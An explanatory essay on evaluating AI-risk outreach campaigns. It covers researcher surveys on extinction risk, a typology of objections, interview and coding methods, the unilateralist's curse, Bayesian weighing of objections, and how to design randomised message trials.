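Researchers have become more worried since these studies. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the fourth in a series of surveys by AI Impacts, which collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. In 2016, researchers typically gave machines an even chance of outdoing humans at every task by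 2061. By the end of 2024, that date was 2042.

The doubling of the median may exaggerate the change. People prefer round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can double when only a modest share of them raise their answers. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of researchers already gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance in 2023, depending on the wording of the question. In 2024 the figure was 51% across three wordings combined.

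The most recent figures come from a much smaller survey. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) apparently describes the same survey, and says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping that development. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible.

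Some older objections persist. Most of the researchers in the Cybernews survey still thought the main risks came from how people would use AI, much as Hobbhahn's academics did in 2022. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

Safety research has also become more respectable. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Applications to one training programme for safety researchers have risen about twentyfold in three years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that prominent researchers publicly backed Coxon's warning about extinction when he resigned from Anthropic. A campaigner who still prepares for objections that were common in 2022 may spend time defending claims that the audience already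 accepts.

### Six kinds of objection

The objections in these studies fall into six kinds: misunderstandings, factual disputes, different priorities, distrust of the messenger, forecasts that a tactic will do harm, and self-interest. Asking what would make the person withdraw an objection helps to identify which kind it is.

People have misunderstood a warning if they reject a claim that the campaigner didn't make. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents thought AI would have no reason to take over because it doesn't feel emotions, but the usual argument doesn't depend on emotions. Such people may think they have heard the case for AI risk and found it silly, and they will then be harder to reach. The campaigner should explain the claim again and ask them to put it in their own words. If they can restate it correctly and still disagree, they haven't misunderstood. Campaigners will be tempted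 to treat too many objections as misunderstandings, because they can then keep all their own beliefs.

In a factual dispute, the objector understands the claim and thinks it is false. For example, 52.4% of the researchers in the Playtech report thought that artificial general intelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough, which is a reason to doubt warnings that it is only a year or two away. Better wording doesn't answer this objection, because the objector may be right. If the campaign is wrong, a more persuasive leaflet will mislead more people, which may lead to bad laws and will make later warnings less credible.

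Some of the movement's own researchers think it has made such errors. Alex Turner told McLean that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was mistaken about reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems with rewards. According to the book, any system trained this way would end up trying to maximise its reward, but Turner thinks this may be true only of some systems. If he is right, a talk that repeats Bostrom's claim needs correcting, even if audiences like it. Campaigners should respond to a factual dispute by examining the evidence, saying what would change their minds, and publicly correcting any mistake.

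Objectors also make factual mistakes. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents thought AI companies "clearly can control" exactly what their systems do. The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence against that.

Someone may accept every fact about AI risk and still have other priorities. Experts' priorities also differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most from a list of 24. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, which came second. Objections about priorities may be a sign that a campaign is insulting possible allies. Two of McLean's interviewees thought that people in AI safety had been too quick to dismiss worries about racism and sexism in AI on the grounds that extinction mattered infinitely more. Campaigners can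 stop ranking the two causes and look for measures that serve both, such as independent audits. Sometimes they will have to accept that a person is busy with something else.

Distrust of the messenger has little to do with the message's content. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the safety community to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Richard Ngo told McLean that the movement raises money, seeks influence in companies and governments, and keeps secrets, so outsiders struggle to distinguish it from a group that simply wants power. Each new appeal may make a distrustful audience more suspicious, and the suspicion may spread to other people who give the same warning.

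Assurances of sincerity are a weak response to people who distrust a campaign's motives. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon insisted that AI developers' fear of extinction "is not a marketing stunt", but a marketer would say the same. It is better to publish who pays for the campaign and let outsiders check its claims. A different speaker may also help. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and found high trust in scientific and international organisations but only moderate trust in most Western technology companies. But the speaker must agree with the message and disclose any payment, or the campaign will give people good reason to distrust it.

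Other critics share the campaign's aim but expect its tactics to defeat it. Leicht's case against a mass movement is one example. Nora Belrose, whom McLean interviewed, argues that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models, make progress more sudden once the pause ended, and push research to places with looser rules. If she is right, the campaign could backfire by winning a pause. Campaigners should ask such critics what they expect to happen, by when, and what they would accept as evidence that they were wrong. They should write down the answers before going ahead, because afterwards both sides will tend to remember the forecast in whatever way suits them.

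Self-interest can lead people to resist a warning even if they believe it. The doctoral students Hobbhahn spoke to knew that moving into AI safety could damage their careers, and some wanted to describe their existing research as safety work instead of changing it. A campaign that pressures such people without offering a way to change may produce a lot of relabelled research and a false sense of progress. Those with more to lose, such as AI companies, may organise against the campaign. More argument won't help much with this kind of resistance, but a research grant, a job or a slower timetable might.

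People who have a stake in AI can still raise valid objections. A professor whose grants depend on AI may be right that the danger is exaggerated, and campaigners have salaries and reputations at stake too. Anyone sorting objections should therefore record self-interest only when people mention it themselves or their behaviour shows it, and should still answer their factual claims.

### How to collect objections

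The interviewer should have no stake in the answers, because people who have just heard a passionate talk will seldom tell the speaker that it was boring or sounded like a cult. A student from another department or a polling firm could do it. Before the first question, the interviewer should say that someone is paying for the interviews, but needn't say who unless asked, in which case the answer should be truthful. At the end, the interviewer should tell all participants who is paying, so that they can withdraw their answers.

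Open questions should come first, because a list of possible objections puts ideas into people's heads and leaves other ideas out. Field asked experts to rate nine statements drawn from objections in Gates's 2022 interviews. None of the nine mentioned who pays for AI safety research or whether its advocates can be trusted, so the ratings couldn't have revealed distrust of the messenger. An interviewer might begin with these questions:

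1. What do you think the speaker was claiming?
2. What, if anything, seemed wrong or put you off?
3. What would have to happen for you to change your mind?
4. Whom would you trust to tell you about this subject?
5. Have you said or done anything differently since you heard it?

The first question helps identify misunderstandings, and the third helps separate factual disputes from different priorities. The interviewer should read out a list of common objections only after these questions, and ask which ones the person shares. The list makes it possible to compare groups, since someone who didn't mention an objection may still hold it.

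Two people should then sort the answers without seeing each other's work. In Rethink Priorities' study, one researcher coded the comments and a second reviewed and recoded them. That will catch mistakes, but a reviewer who sees the first codes is likely to be influenced by them. At least one coder should also be sceptical of the campaign, because a supporter may see a misunderstanding where a sceptic sees a factual dispute.

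Simple agreement between coders can be misleading. Suppose two coders read 100 comments and each marks ten as distrust, but they choose the same comment only five times. They also agree that 85 comments don't express distrust, so they agree on 90% of the comments. Yet they would agree on 82% even if each had picked ten comments at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

*Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

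If two coders labeling comments for distrust agree on 90% of them, but would agree on 82% by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders should then discuss the comments they disagreed on, write a clearer definition of distrust, and try it on a new batch.

A campaign should put most of its work into finding people who unsubscribed, walked out of a talk or turned down an invitation. It can then ask them a single question. Many won't reply, so it is better to pay for 30 answers from them than to collect 300 more from people who stayed to the end.

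### How politeness and self-selection distort the answers

The 28 researchers who rated introductions to AI safety knew that Gates and Burns supported such work, and one of the talks they rated was by Gates, who had not yet paid them. Gates noted that they seemed happy to criticise, and their comments on that talk didn't look unusual. But participants can criticise details and still give an extra point to a talk by a friend or employer. A campaign could estimate the effect of politeness by assigning participants at random to one of its own staff or to an outsider, then comparing how kind they are to each.

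An interviewer's politeness can also skew results. If researchers had already rejected the arguments for alignment work, Gates was less likely to ask whether they would consider doing it, to spare them frustration. Of the 55 who answered that question, 13 were potentially interested. That share would probably have been lower if Gates had asked all 97 researchers.

Self-selection can distort a survey even more. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. If 15% of the worried researchers answer a survey and only 5% of the others do, the respondents will be 60 worried researchers and 30 unworried ones. Two-thirds of the respondents will be worried, although only 40% of all the researchers are. The response rate in this example is 9%, and it was about 10% for both Field's survey and the latest one by AI Impacts.

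At least one prominent critic is missing from the AI Impacts results for this reason. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in an earlier round and declined to answer. He thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer", and objected that some had respondents assume machines would one day outperform humans.

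According to Portfolio, AI Impacts found its survey participants through academic publications, so it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Coxon says that people there privately believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If so, the survey may have missed some of the most worried researchers as well as some of the most sceptical.

Weighting the answers by age or job can correct for some of this, but it doesn't help if worried and unworried people of the same age and job reply at different rates. Researchers can instead choose a random sample of those who didn't answer, offer them a much shorter survey and a larger payment, and see whether their views differ from those of the people who answered the first time. Dietterich might still refuse, but researchers could ask him which questions he would have asked instead.

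## How to weigh objections and test a campaign before enlarging it

After collecting and sorting objections, a campaigner has to decide which of them should stop her. She will never run anything if she drops every campaign that somebody dislikes. But if she goes ahead whenever she feels confident, she may do harm, and so may every other campaigner who follows the same rule.

### When any one group can go ahead

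In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have brought rabbits and hadn't, but one person was enough, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate the curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, whoever most overestimates the value of an action tends to take it.

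In their model, each actor's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The chance that somebody acts is then:

*Chance that at least one acts = 1 − (chance that a given actor holds back)^N*

Suppose a harmful campaign has a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate of that value has an independent error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead by mistake only if the error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so somebody launches the campaign 58% of the time, even though nobody is selfish or biased. The same thing happens at auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, because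 all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

AI-risk outreach fits the model only in part. Any group can release a film or stage a stunt without asking the others, and all of them may suffer for it. But the model assumes the actors' errors are independent, while campaigners often read the same essays and share funders. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful launch would fall back to 16%, but asking the other four for advice would be useless. The model also assumes it doesn't matter who acts, but a warning from a respected scientist can have a different effect from one given by a stranger.

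Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. One is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This may be enough, but people often disagree even when they have the same facts, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous.

Actors who can't talk to each other can each require a higher estimate of a campaign's value before launching it. A sensible bidder at an auction asks what the item is probably worth if everyone else has bid less, and bids below her first estimate. A campaigner can likewise ask what her plan is probably worth if she is the most optimistic of everyone who could carry it out. If the true values of campaigns also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should launch only if their estimate is at least about 1. The chance that any of them launches the campaign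 worth −1 then falls from 50% to 9%, while a campaign worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

The actors can instead decide by majority vote. In the first example, the five actors would then approve the harmful campaign only 3% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. When a real vote is impractical, a campaigner can try to predict how the group would vote and act on that prediction.

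It isn't obvious who should vote. If only groups that could run the campaign take part, the vote leaves out any group that never built a mailing list because it thought mass campaigns were harmful. It also leaves out the public, who will live with the results.

Giving every objector a veto would be the opposite mistake. If the campaign's true value is +1, each of five actors has a 16% chance of thinking it harmful, so at least one would veto it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If every expert who doubted that politicians would listen to ControlAI had held a veto, the group would never have briefed the 112 lawmakers who later backed its campaign.

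History also gives some reason to doubt that campaigners should defer to their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with his security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that strong pressure to conform may have held back too many good ideas in earlier centuries. The case for deferring is therefore weaker in a field that already discourages people from speaking up. AI safety was arguably such a field before 2023, but that description fits less well now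 that the field has super PACs and bestselling books.

### What an objection is worth

An objection is evidence of harm only to the extent that people object more often to harmful campaigns than to harmless ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

*Odds of harm after an objection = odds before × (chance of the objection if the campaign is harmful ÷ chance of it if the campaign is harmless)*

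In an invented example, a campaigner thinks there is a 20% chance that her campaign would do harm, which is odds of 1 to 4. She consults three reviewers, each of whom objects to 60% of harmful campaigns and 30% of harmless ones. One objection doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of harm. The effect of three objections depends on where they came from.

| What the three reviewers do | Chance of harm |
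|---|---|
| All three object independently | 67% |
| Two object independently and one doesn't | 36% |
| All three object because of the same source | 33% |
| None of them objects | 4% |

Three people who object because they read the same critical essay add no more evidence than the essay does, though they may sound like a consensus. The campaigner should therefore ask each reviewer how they reached their view, and collect the answers before the reviewers talk to one another. She should also count the reviewers who didn't object. If three of 30 independent reviewers of this kind objected, that would be strong evidence that the campaign was harmless, because about nine would normally object even to a harmless one.

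If someone would object to any campaign, his objection is no evidence that this one is harmful. The facts he cites may still matter, though. If a lobbyist for an AI company points out that a similar film flopped in Ohio, the campaigner can look up what happened there and take it into account.

This method's weak point is its 60% and 30% figures, because few reviewers have a record from which to calculate them. If reviewers object to 50% of harmful campaigns and 40% of harmless ones, three independent objections raise the chance of harm only to 33%, the same as one objection from a reviewer with the 60% and 30% rates. Different experts may also make different mistakes. In *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024) found that when forecasting what would strengthen support for democracy, practitioners were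 better at recognising what would work and academics at recognising what wouldn't, so a campaigner who treats their judgments as interchangeable will misjudge both.

She also needs to know how bad the harm would be. If it would be twice as large as the benefit, the campaign is worth running only while the chance of harm is below one in three. In the example, the chance is below that limit before she hears any objections, exactly at it after one, and well above it after three independent ones.

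### How well people foresee a message's effect

Many objections, and most replies to them, are predictions about how other people will react. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and over 21,000 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. Practitioners with long experience, or who called themselves experts on the issue, did no better. Kalla is quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* as saying that people who write political messages seem to have "fairly poor intuitions" about them.

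Forecasters did better in other studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages would persuade Americans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, though all three groups overestimated the effects. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined forecasts for 100 research projects and found that the average forecast predicted the real effect quite well. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and the most confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

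These results fit together fairly well, since averaging many forecasts cancels out some of the individual errors. A campaigner who wants a forecast should therefore ask many people and average their answers, rather than rely on one experienced consultant or, worse, on whoever sounds most certain.

People also misjudge their own side. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, asked 795 Americans how 60 news articles about climate change would affect readers who didn't believe in it. Climate advocates expected roughly no effect, while sceptics expected the articles to backfire on fellow sceptics by about half a standard deviation. The researchers then recruited 1,000 sceptics and randomly assigned two-thirds to read one of the articles and the rest to read about an unrelated subject such as space exploration. Those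 who read about climate change became more concerned about it, by 0.23 standard deviations. Even the 35 articles that both groups had expected to backfire made readers' overall attitudes slightly more favourable.

The sceptics' forecast was wrong, but the articles did little of what a campaigner would want. On average, they didn't change readers' support for climate policies, what readers intended to do, or how readers divided a bonus between groups for and against climate action. The advocates' pessimistic forecast was nearly right on all three. The researchers measured attitudes right after people read the articles, so we don't know how long the extra concern lasted.

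An objector knows how he reacted to a campaign, but the study suggests that he can't reliably predict how people like him will react. That is a reason for campaigners to treat "this put me off" and "this will put people like me off" as separate claims. The prediction is still worth testing, and a cheap test may be enough.

### What campaigns gain from experiments

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on every experiment that American campaigns ran on one testing platform, Swayable, in the 2018 and 2020 elections. The 146 experiments tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. The complete set matters because campaigns might otherwise have shared only their successes.

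The average advert raised support for a candidate by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020 it raised support by 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in other races. In most of these comparisons, the adverts' effects varied by more than chance could explain. The standard deviation of their true effects on vote choice was about half the average effect, so adverts were commonly 50% better or worse than average. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives the 2018 standard deviation as 1.4 points, which corrects the article's 1.5 without changing its conclusions.

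The adverts' features didn't reliably predict which ones would work better. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether adverts did better when they were negative, cited facts, aroused anger or used an ordinary person as the speaker. Of 39 comparisons across elections, only one gave a consistent result, which was that "pushier" adverts did more for a candidate's image in 2020. That result didn't extend to votes, and the raters barely agreed on which adverts were pushy. A campaigner who has read that fear works, or that it doesn't, should therefore be slow to assume the same of her own film.

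Good adverts are hard to recognise, so testing them can be good value. Hewitt and colleagues simulated US Senate campaigns that paid $15,000 to produce each advert and $2.50 per test participant. The campaigns won the most votes when they spent about 10–13% of their media budgets on testing. Testing gained about 1,600 extra votes with a total budget of $1 million and about 15,000 with $5 million.

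These gains are estimates from a simulation, and several of the article's co-authors have a financial interest in Swayable. Adverts have far smaller effects on television than in surveys, so the researchers divided the survey effects by about 100. The simulation still assumes that an advert that does better in a survey will do proportionally better on television. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018), a review of 49 field experiments, puts the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections at zero. Outreach about AI risk may have more effect, because voters in those elections have strong party loyalties and most people have no such loyalty about AI risk yet. Even so, a film that moves a survey panel by 3 points will probably move the town that watches it by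 less.

### From an objection to a trial

No published procedure covers all of this for AI-risk outreach, but the evidence supports one like the following. The example is a group that wants to show a short film about extinction from AI in town halls across the country.

1. **Turn each objection into a prediction.** If someone says the film will put churchgoers off, the group should ask by how much, compared with what, and when. The answer might be that four weeks later, churchgoers who saw the film will be at least 5 points less likely to support safety tests than churchgoers who didn't. The objector should agree to the wording.
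2. **Fix the measures of harm and a stopping rule.** The group should write down which groups it will examine, what it will ask them and what result would make it stop, before it sees any data. Useful measures include support for a specific law, trust in people who warn about AI, and willingness to hear another talk.
3. **Run a pilot.** Twenty or thirty people watch the film and explain it in their own words. This will reveal confusing scenes, but it can't measure effects. Even with 50 people in each group, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 20 points.
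4. **Randomise.** Chance decides who sees the film and who sees one on another subject. A third group could see a milder film about AI for comparison.
5. **Follow up after some weeks.** An outsider questions everyone again, including people who walked out. If far more of the film's viewers than of the others refuse to answer, that is a warning sign too, because the missing viewers may be the ones it annoyed.
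6. **Enlarge in steps.** The group might choose 20 towns and draw lots for the ten that get the film first. The other ten serve as a comparison and get it later if all goes well.

A pilot can test some of the six kinds of objection better than others. If the objection is that people distrust the messenger, the group can reveal who paid for the film to a random half of the viewers and see whether they react differently from the rest. If the objection is that viewers will misunderstand the film, the pilot will show whether they do. But viewers' reactions can't show whether the film is wrong about how AI systems learn, so the group should take objections like that to computer scientists.

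Campaigners might decide to pause if support falls by an estimated 3 points or more in any group they named in advance, and to enlarge the campaign only if the results rule out a fall that large. If 1,100 people from one group see each film, a harmless film would trigger a pause about 8% of the time by chance. With five such groups, roughly a third of harmless films would trigger at least one pause. After a pause, campaigners should therefore test the film on a larger sample of the group that triggered it, and drop the film only if the fall shows up again.

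Looking at the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. If a campaign has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. Testing five times as the data come in, and stopping at the first significant result, raises that chance to about 14%. Organizers can deal with this by deciding on the number of tests beforehand and dividing the 5% among them. They may also reasonably demand less evidence to stop a campaign than to declare it a success, because a needless pause usually does less damage than months of unnoticed harm.

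Campaigners should also repeat the test on a new sample before they spend much money. If they test ten films and pick the one with the best score, that score tends to be partly luck. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a message that had increased people's intention to follow public health advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic had no significant effect about two weeks later, in nearly identical conditions. The earlier success may have been chance, or people may have made up their minds about the pandemic in between. News about AI also changes quickly, so a result from before the Hugging Face break-in might not have held after it.

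### An average that hides harm

Now imagine that the film moves 65% of its audience 3 points towards the campaign's aim, moves another 25% away from it by 5 points, and moves the last 10% away by 8. These numbers are invented. The average is:

*0.65 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 − 0.10 × 8 = −0.1 points*

A group that looked only at this average would conclude that the film had no effect, even though it put off a third of its viewers. If the 10% were mostly officials, the result would be much worse than it looks, because the net-effect sum gives officials more weight than other viewers. But if the group can tell the 65% apart from the rest, it can show the film only to them.

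Finding such effects takes many people. For a yes-or-no question, the number needed in each arm of a trial (the people who see one of the films) is roughly:

*People per arm = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who say yes in the two arms. The 7.85 reflects the conventional choices of a two-sided significance test at 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A trial needs about 4,400 people per arm, or 8,800 in all, to detect a rise from 50% to 53%. Detecting a change of the same size within a quarter of the sample takes about four times as many people, because only one participant in four counts. Showing that this quarter reacted 3 points differently from everyone else takes more than five times the original 8,800.

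Larger harms are easier to detect. With 4,400 people per arm, the trial would include about 1,100 per arm from the group that moved 5 points away and 440 from the group that moved 8 points away. If about half of each group would have said yes without the film, researchers would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting each fall, provided they had named the groups in advance. If they looked for harmed groups only afterwards, they would also find harm in groups that had suffered none.

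At $2.50 a person, 8,800 people cost $22,000 and 35,200 cost $88,000. A small group may not have that much, but it could save money by recruiting 4,400 churchgoers per arm directly instead of finding them through a general sample. It could also ask people's views before and after the film. This roughly halves the number needed if the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, although the first questions may make people suspicious. Several groups could also share the cost of one trial and publish the results.

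If a group can afford only a small trial, it should describe the result honestly, because "we found no sign of harm" may mean only that too few people took part. With 4,400 people per arm, an estimated effect of zero has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, which rules out a fall of 3 points. With 1,100 per arm, the margin is about 4 points, so the same estimate doesn't rule out a fall of that size.

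### What a trial can't measure

Message tests miss some of the harms that critics of outreach fear most. An ordinary trial is unlikely to include anyone who will later found an AI company or carry out an attack, so a group has to rely on reasoning and precaution to address those risks. For example, it can ask whether its film makes AI sound like a prize or leaves viewers feeling that nothing lawful will help.

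Most trials also leave out opponents' reactions. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of experiments on public support for policies, notes this limitation in its own field. It found that telling people a policy doesn't work reduces support by about as much as telling them it works increases support. A campaign that gains 3 points in a trial without rebuttals could therefore lose them all once the industry replies. Researchers can partly simulate that reply by showing some participants the film followed by the best rebuttal they can find, preferably one written by a real critic. They still won't learn whether the film would provoke the industry into spending more.

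Partisanship develops too slowly for a trial of a few weeks to detect. Researchers can show people the same proposal with a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor or both, and measure how much the sponsor's party affects their responses. But they can't test whether a senator will decide next year to make AI safety her party's cause. Panel surveys could show how such a decision affected voters, but only after most campaigns have ended.

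A trial also can't show whether its measure of success is the right one. Voters might support a law after seeing the film, and the law might still concentrate power in a few companies or give people a false sense of security. *Quotes* adds that campaigners should ask whether they have allowed for harms and benefits that nobody has discovered yet. They can hardly quantify these, but they can avoid calling a film safe when they know only that it didn't reduce support for one law among the people they asked.

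### When waiting does more harm

Campaigners can object that testing takes months and that delay can also do harm. If a legislature votes in six weeks, a trial that ends in ten weeks comes too late to guide the campaign before the vote. Someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe within a year or two will see every month spent testing as lost time.

One way to judge the objection is to compare the harm a test would prevent with the good it would lose. Say that a campaign has an 80% chance of doing 50 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and that waiting three months for a test would lose a tenth of the good. (These numbers are invented too.) On average, the delay loses 0.8 × 5, or 4 units of good. If the test also wrongly stops one good campaign in 20, that loses nearly 2 more. But if it reveals four out of five harmful campaigns, it prevents 0.2 × 0.8 × 100, or 16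 units of harm, so it is well worth the wait. If the chance of harm were 5%, the test would prevent only 4 units of harm and lose about 7 units of good, so the group should go ahead without the test.

Short timelines make delay more harmful, but they also leave less time to repair the damage if a campaign goes wrong, so they are a better reason to run a quick test than to skip testing. A survey experiment with online participants can be finished in days, and a group can skip testing in towns and the long follow-up if it has no time for them.

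When there is no time to test, or the two sides of the comparison are close, a group should decide by how easily it could undo the action. It can start small and watch what happens with a web page, an advert or a tour of town halls, because it can stop any of these. It should consult people outside the group first, and give their objections more weight, before doing something it can't easily undo, such as making a film that could become famous and make the cause look ridiculous, allying with one party, or publishing a dangerous technique. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even reversible mistakes matter, because people may not notice the harm until it is done, and groups that disagree may waste their efforts undoing each other's work.

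Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If a bill that would ban safety rules for ten years comes to a vote on Friday, a group that stays silent until its trial is complete will lose its chance to influence the vote. It would do better to send its most cautious message to the few undecided legislators and keep the untested film for later.
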